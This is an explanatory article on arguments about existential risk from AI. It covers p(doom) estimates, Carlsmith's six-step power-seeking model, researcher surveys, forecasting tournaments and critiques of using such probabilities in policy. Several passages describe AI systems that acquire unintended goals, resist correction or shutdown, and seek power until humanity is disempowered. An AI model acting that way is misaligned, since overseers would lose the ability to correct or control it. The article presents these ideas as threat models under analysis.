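# Moral urgency and quantitative forecasts in arguments about existential risk from AI

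## The parts of the argument and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some of the best-known researchers in the field and the heads of several companies that build these systems take the possibility seriously. Other researchers of similar standing think it is remote or fanciful. People who warn of it usually combine numerical forecasts, such as the odds of a catastrophe or the year in which machines will overtake people, with a moral appeal that everything anyone values is at stake.

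### Stake, probability, deadline, demand

These arguments have four parts. The stake is what would be lost, which is every living person or, in the larger versions, every generation that might have followed. The probability is how likely the loss is, the deadline is when it could happen, and the demand is what somebody ought to do about it. A reader can accept one part and reject another. For example, someone can consistently think that AI could kill everyone, that the odds are one in a thousand, and that the proposed remedy would increase the risk.

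All four appear in a short public exchange of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. In the version NDTV printed, Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. It was apparently Coxon who made the demand, writing that heading off a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

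Coxon and Hubinger agree, but their claims are not quite the same. Coxon gives a date without odds, while Hubinger gives odds for a period that runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's date. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, so his figure concerns a kind of system that nobody has yet built. The demand is by far the most tentative part of the argument, worded as something that "may" be needed, while the stake is stated as total and without qualification. More senior people had already said much the same at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the difference this time to how widely Coxon's post spread.

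### The one-sentence statement of 2023

A well-known earlier warning leaves out half of these parts. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement includes a stake and a demand, but no odds or date.

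The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honor) for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders at Meta did not.

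The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) recounts that a preamble more than twice as long explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct text might overcome this. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a plainer reason in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC, writing that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

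Leaving out the odds also made the coalition possible, or at least much easier to form. Hendrycks has put his own figure above 80 percent, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is big enough to take seriously, and both could sign the same sentence without changing their minds. The demand for a "global priority" is just as broad. It doesn't commit signers to a pause, law or treaty, so a company could sign the statement and still train a larger model.

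The sentence uses a comparison instead of a number. The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war conveys how large a priority is meant, without anyone having to defend an estimate. But it is easy to stretch. The signed sentence is about how much priority the danger should get, and someone could agree with it while thinking nuclear war far more likely. The center's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", instead makes a claim about the size of the danger. In the release, Hendrycks added some of the urgency that the sentence lacks, though still without a date. He recalled that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and argued that it was not too early to build safeguards.

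### Machines beyond human ability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and this affects any forecast. Someone who defines AGI as a program that passes a broad set of tests will expect it sooner than someone who defines it as one that could take over almost any office job. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most extinction arguments are about superintelligence. AGI matters to them as the step before it, because machines as good as people at AI research could help build better machines.

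Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its goals by hand, so it may end up with goals they did not intend without anyone noticing. If the system were much more capable than people, it might resist correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from achieving those goals. People might then have no way to regain control.

### What counts as existential

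An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) described an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted dangers by how widely they reach and whether recovery is possible, and called only those that are both global and terminal "existential". This excludes a genocide, which is terminal for its victims but local, and a worldwide recession, which is global but which people get through.

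Unlike ordinary usage, this definition excludes a disaster that kills billions if the survivors could eventually rebuild. It also includes a future in which nobody dies early but some regime or machine permanently prevents humanity from fulfilling its potential. Deciding whether a future fits that second case requires a view of what humanity's potential is, which is much harder to agree on than whether everyone is dead.

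Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, object that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale counts as a lesser class of risk. Bostrom did write that the worst catastrophes in history are, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His reason for a separate category was practical, since existential risks, as he put it in the paper's abstract, have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. People learn to manage most dangers by surviving early accidents, which is impossible with extinction. This is a sound reason to study existential risks separately, but it gives weaker support for treating all other catastrophes as minor.

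### From Good's machine to p(doom)

The worry predates Bostrom's terms. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. He thought this might end in "a Utopia or [...] the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Later futurists called this explosion the singularity.

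Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", a conclusion that few people who now cite him would endorse. Like people who warn about AI today, he thought human survival was at stake, and the word "early" even implies a deadline of sorts, but he wanted the machine built quickly. Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote the paper almost always omit this sentence. It shows that believing human survival is at stake is not enough to decide whether to build or stop, because that decision also requires some idea of how likely disaster is on each path.

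Bostrom's 2002 paper helped turn scattered speculation about extinction into an academic subject, which included numerical estimates from the start. The philosopher John Leslie had already put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries above 30 percent. Bostrom argued in the paper that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and the astronomer Martin Rees later gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving this century. These figures cover all causes, and they are estimates of different outcomes over different periods.

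Attaching a number to such beliefs became common in the rationalist community, an online circle around the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better, partly by stating how confident they are. The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment there by the programmer Tim Tyler, a skeptic, who wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". He suspected that people enjoyed heroic roles and that fear was good marketing, and he noted how often prophets had wrongly predicted the end of the world. Others replied that our being alive is no evidence of safety, and that there are now plausible ways for the world to end. Tyler answered that he was pointing to how long the world had lasted. He was writing about doom in general; the term later came to mean doom from AI.

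Two books brought the subject to a wider audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk recommended on Twitter, applied the methods of analytic philosophy to what The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough probabilities for the dangers of the coming century, including pandemics and nuclear war, and AI's was the highest at about one in ten. In March 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, and prominent scientists began to warn of the danger in public. Asking people for their probability of an AI catastrophe had been an inside joke among rationalists, but chief executives now face the question too, and "everyone has their number", according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*.

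### What the number means

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes a claim. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an introductory page, explains that a p(doom) of 20 percent does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of past cases. The number is not based on a count of past events, unlike an insurer's estimate that one house in a thousand will burn this year. The word "doom" also does not imply that the outcome is inevitable.

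People who state a p(doom) seldom say which catastrophe they mean. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the possibilities: AI kills us within five to ten years, it kills us within 80 to 200 years, we die shortly after AGI arrives, or we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. The last two probabilities are conditional on the machine being built, so a person who doubts that anyone will build it can hold a high conditional figure and a low overall one. King thinks the different readings could have wildly different probabilities, and wants people working to reduce the risk to stop using the term.

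Bostrom's two-part definition adds another ambiguity. Some people use "doom" to mean the death of everybody, while others include a future in which everyone alive does very well but humanity achieves only a small part of what it might have. An estimate should also depend on what people are assumed to do in the meantime, such as whether they adopt strict worldwide regulation. People who quote a bare p(doom) leave this assumption out, so the figure can sound like a constant of nature when it depends partly on how people respond to it.

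### Odds and absolutes

Probabilities are useful for making trade-offs. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can ask how much it is worth giving up to lower it to 9 percent, and whether that reduction would justify the delay in new medicines that a slower AI industry might cause. The standard tool is expected value, which multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

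A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or convenience and find it offensive to be asked to trade. Most parents, for example, would not put a price on their child and would think worse of anyone who asked them to. Warnings about AI often treat humanity's survival as a sacred value while also estimating the odds of losing it, and these two approaches are hard to reconcile. Some people who worry about AI say that refining the estimate is wasted effort, since even a 1 percent risk would justify pursuing alignment research as far as it can go. But if 1 percent and 50 percent justify the same demand, an opponent who argues the estimate down from 50 to 1 has not weakened the case for it.

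An argument can combine moral urgency with a quantitative forecast if it treats the stake as enormous but not absolute. A 1 percent risk would then justify a great deal of expense, but not every possible measure. A person who argues this way has to accept two limits that someone who treats the stake as absolute will reject: the demand for action lapses at some probability, perhaps a very small one, and some sacrifices are too great to ask.

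## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are estimated

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every published estimate of the probability of one relies on people's judgment. The methods differ in whose judgment they use and how much work those people do before answering. A scientist may name a number in an interview. Other people split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, survey thousands of researchers, or pay forecasters to debate each other for months.

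### Individual estimates

The best-known figures are personal judgments, and the people who state them are mostly answering different questions.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, as a figure that is not unreasonable | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | September 2025 |
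| Elon Musk | About 10–30% | Varies between remarks, up to the end of humanity | None stated | Several occasions |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next hundred years | 2020 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 95% | Everyone dies | If someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Undated |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | April 2024 |

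Hinton and Ord give similar probabilities for different risks. Hinton was talking about the death of every human within ten years, while Ord's figure covers a century and includes futures in which people survive with their prospects ruined. A 10 percent risk that recurred every decade would come to about 65 percent over a century. Hinton doesn't claim that the risk would recur, but he would have to rule that out before his estimate could be compared with Ord's.

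Amodei's wording could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional, so someone who expects governments to ban superhuman AI could accept his figure and still think humanity will probably be fine. LeCun added that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out, which is a stronger claim than his number, because Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01 percent.

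Newer estimates are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a period, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person may also give different probabilities for different outcomes, any of which could be called their p(doom). In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and roughly a 50 percent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

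Journalists drop some of the qualifications when they repeat the figures. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* instead reports Hinton as stating that there is a 10 percent chance. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly applies Evan Hubinger's estimate to the next decade, but the summary at the top uses "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

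Most people who state a number don't explain how they reached it. Hinton is a partial exception. In 2024 he said his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he gave 10–20 percent after taking other people's views into account. Adjusting this way is reasonable when well-informed people disagree with you, but it means the public estimates aren't independent, so a cluster of experts around 10 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. People may also move their estimates toward their colleagues' to avoid embarrassment. A respondent quoted in *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65 percent to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10 percent, for fear of seeming weird.

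In 2023, Yoshua Bengio partly explained how he estimated the probability of AI catastrophe. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50 percent. If it did, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would turn against humanity at scale, or that its users would turn it against humanity. Combining these with other inputs, he arrived at around 20 percent. His estimate was an informal version of one that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had worked out at book length in 2021.

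### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the event into six steps and assigned a probability to each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
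| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
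| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 40 percent in the fifth row, for example, has to be the chance of total disempowerment in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

The main advantage of this method over a single p(doom) estimate is that it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be fairly easy can replace the 40 percent in the third row with 10 percent, which lowers the total from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

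The total is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps, which is well within reasonable uncertainty, raises the result to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10 percent. Adding eight points to each of the first five steps would produce that figure, but Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published which steps he changed, according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics.

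Critics of the method argue that splitting an event into many stages makes the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, and he won. One surprise doesn't refute a 2 percent forecast, but the reasoning is flawed. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

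If power-seeking AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have learned that their defenses were worse than they thought, and the probability of losing control altogether should go up. Someone who estimates the probability of each step separately may not adjust enough for this. People also dislike writing 98 or 99 percent, and slightly low estimates for six steps multiply to a much lower total. The method also leaves out any route to disaster that the estimator didn't think of, which amounts to giving it zero probability.

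Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, however long the chain of steps, if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Without a chain, there is the opposite danger that a vivid story will seem likely because nobody has checked its parts.

Bates's essay contains a small test of the objection, although he didn't present it as one. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the odds of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and to give a single overall estimate. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gives 18.7 percent, while the overall estimates average 23.2 percent. Among the 14 respondents who described themselves as experts, the figures are 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Bates reasonably took this as a sign that people's answers were roughly consistent, but in both cases the product is lower than the overall estimate, as critics of long chains would predict.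 The sample is small and self-selected, and the comparison can't show whether the products were too low or the overall estimates too high.

### Bates on misleading averages

Bates made a different criticism, with the opposite implication. He was writing for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI is invented. Bates thought such estimates went wrong because they used a single number for every step, when people were often unsure of the right number by a factor of ten or more.

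A made-up example shows what he meant. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two steps, and that each has a probability of either 10 or 90 percent, but nobody can tell which. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 25 percent. But there are four equally likely combinations. The risk is 81 percent if both steps are likely, 9 percent in the two cases where only one is, and 1 percent if neither is. The average of the four is still 25 percent, but none of them has that risk, and in three of them the risk is much lower.

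More steps make the imbalance worse, since one low value is enough to make the whole product small. When Bates ran his survey answers through such a model, his best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6 percent. He warned readers not to rely on this number either, because "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain, and he preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

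Bates's figure of 1.6 percent comes from answers that average around 20 percent. Uncertainty alone can't cause such a drop in an ordinary mean. As the example with two steps shows, the mean of the products equals the product of the means if the steps are independent. Bates's figure must therefore be another kind of average, one that gives more weight to the low-risk worlds. Calculating an expected value requires the ordinary mean, which the few very dangerous worlds keep high.

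The result also depends on how the steps are correlated. If one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, decides whether both steps in the example are likely, no world has one likely step and one unlikely step. Half the worlds then have a risk of 81 percent and the other half 1 percent. Bates acknowledged that his conclusion needed "quite specific structural assumptions". He pointed out that a pessimist could use the same mathematics to argue that if we aren't in a safe world, we probably face a risk far above the average. He also did not consider 1.6 percent negligible, and wrote that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing him.

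### Surveys of AI researchers

A single author's inputs can be eccentric, which is one reason to survey many people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest-running effort, with four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest edition. The newest results came out in September 2026, but researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers reflect the AI of that time.

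Researchers in that edition gave a median probability of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, which 1,489 people had answered between them, about a quarter of them gave at least 25 percent. Neither figure is more correct, since the median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks and the mean reflects the much greater worry of a sizable group.

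In 2023 the median for the same question was 5 percent, so it doubled in a year. The doubling probably exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 percent, and the median jumps from one to the next as soon as slightly more than half of the answers reach the higher number. In the newest edition's pooled answers, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, so the median barely reached 10 percent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

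The wording of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions. One asks about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the median answer was 10 percent for the version about losing control and 5 percent for the other two. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted himself, since different people answered each version. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the event easier to imagine. In the published account of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38 to 51 percent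 of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, depending on the question.

The time limit matters less than one might expect. A commenter under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that the limit explained some of the differences between versions, but found it far-fetched that much of the danger lies more than a century away.

A more serious worry is that the researchers who respond may not represent those invited. For the newest edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 15 percent in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested a bias toward alarm.

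Grace's reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is fairly convincing against the specific charge that worried researchers inflated the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered payment for taking part, and about 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore seem unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm. Their median was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's.

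Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Some people may also refuse because they dislike this kind of research. When AI Impacts asked people who had declined why, only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Still, the choice of whom to survey probably matters more than the response rate. For example, before a February 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

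It is also possible that people who say 5 percent mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and compare predictions, once gave members of the public a few examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. Her reply seems right for technically trained researchers, many of whom gave 10 percent or more, but the size of the effect is a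 reason to distrust polls of the general public on this question.

Respondents may also differ on what they are estimating. Grace concedes that the survey can't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment, and that extinction may account for only a small part of the total probability. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines claiming that researchers see a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

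Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the median in the latest survey of researchers, but Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which include published polls of experts. Counting the models as additional experts would largely mean counting the same opinions twice.

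### The persuasion tournament

The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes to complete. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out what people would say after months of thinking and arguing. The participants were 80 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on mostly short-run political and economic questions.

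Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers offered money for good forecasts and for persuasive reasoning. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, they also rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' answers, on the theory that someone who understands the arguments well should be good at this.

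The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.25 to 12 percent. A quarter of them therefore gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 percent among the experts and 2.1 percent among the superforecasters.

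The experts and superforecasters were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds, and the two groups ended up almost as far apart as they began. Their disagreement therefore isn't simply due to one side not having heard the other's case. Participants could leave if they found the debate unrewarding, and about half of the experts did, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

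It isn't obvious which group to believe. The superforecasters' accuracy has been measured, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and have many similar past cases to learn from. The AI experts know the technology better, but some of them entered the field because they were already worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed more sharply. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven, one skeptical and one concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. After weeks of reading and discussion, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent.

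The researchers had hoped to find events in the next few years that would settle the disagreement, but the events they found would close at most a small part of the gap between the groups. The groups differed on longer-term questions, such as how quickly AI would gain power over the physical world and how well societies would respond. These differences rested on a disagreement about which side had the burden of proof. Skeptics thought that the extinction of a numerous and adaptable species was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, while the concerned group thought that building something more capable than humans was itself extraordinary and had to be shown to be safe.

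The gap was much narrower over longer periods. The skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. Many of the skeptics weren't confident that advanced AI would turn out well, but they expected the danger to develop too slowly to arrive by 2100.

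### The newest panel figures

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the round from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked them for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses about the same threshold for a catastrophic risk, which it distinguishes from an existential one.

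This time the question specified how capable AI would be in 2030, an assumption that most people leave unstated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For the period up to 2030 alone, the figures are 0.08 and 1 percent. Two experts who agree completely about how dangerous any given level of AI would be could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of five or more, only because they expect different rates of progress.

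The panel's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. This suggests that superforecasters aren't just more relaxed about AI. They think serious accidents are likely, but doubt that one would kill a tenth of humanity.

The definition of catastrophe can get lost when an estimate is repeated. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They judged that 18 of these each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a large enough cyberattack could cause such losses without killing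 anyone. NDTV set the finding beside Hinton's remark about the death of all humans and presented it as one of the less alarming estimates. It also reported the 18 separate judgments as a single 10 percent chance.

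## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They are concerned about a state using a probability to justify limits on what people may do, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models. People can't opt out of a law, so those who lose by it are owed an explanation, and a government can explain the probability only if the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers forecasting existential risk, or to companies using the forecasts privately.

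Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction from AI cannot persuade a skeptic by counting similar past cases, reasoning from a theory, or pointing to their good record on other questions.

### Past cases and physical models

A set of similar past cases is called a reference class. A car insurer might estimate a customer's risk from all the drivers in the customer's city. Choosing a different set of drivers could change the estimate by perhaps 20 percent, but it would still be accurate enough for setting prices. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

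The choice of comparison can determine the estimated risk of extinction from AI. No technology has ever killed everyone, so someone who compares AI to earlier technologies will put the risk near zero, while someone who compares it to encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, will put it much higher. According to Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that subjective probabilities have this problem too, because a person has to decide what kind of event AI extinction is before deciding how confident to be.

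Uniqueness is a matter of degree, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had left before, but forecasters could group a Greek exit with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from international agreements. Nuclear war also has few precedents, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet few people think governments should ignore the chance of another. So a danger can deserve a policy without having a reference class. But this doesn't justify basing policy on the forecasts, because deterrence and arms control don't depend on an agreed probability of nuclear war.

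Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics give an idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

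Even plentiful data may not help much when the danger depends on human behavior. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this figure very seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line curves down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller. The asteroid estimate has a similar weakness, since astronomers can work out how often a large asteroid will be on course for Earth but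 not how likely we are to deflect it.

### Judgment without a model

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the 2022 persuasion tournament. After months of debate, an AI expert near the top of the experts' range and a superforecaster near the bottom of the superforecasters' range gave extinction probabilities that differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, they suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by lowering global temperatures to make computers run faster.

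Disagreement this wide means that many of the estimates are badly wrong, but some could still be roughly right, and it doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to one-off events. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends such probabilities, with examples that include Joe Biden winning the 2024 election, people landing on Mars before 2050, and AI destroying humanity this century. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle. They object that the existing AI estimates are too poor to justify laws, though they accept that this could change.

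Numbers are also clearer than the words people would otherwise use. One person might call a 2 percent risk "extremely unlikely" while another reserves the phrase for one in a million, and a government would want to know which they meant. Regularly updated forecasts can also show that a danger is growing. In December 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its combined forecast rose from 34 percent on December 15 to 45 percent on January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. During those weeks Foreign Policy published an article arguing that an attack was unlikely, and Al Jazeera published one ruling it out.

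This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it only partly carries over to AI. The Ukraine forecasters had fresh evidence and found out within three months whether they were right. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of AI catastrophe may never find out. Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could show that such a person was wrong, since if AI goes well they can say they always gave that a 70 percent chance. The same is true of a single 30 percent forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster can also show that it rains on about 30 percent of the days that get this forecast. It is unclear whether anyone could have a comparable record for events as rare as extinction.

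### Scoring forecasts of rare events

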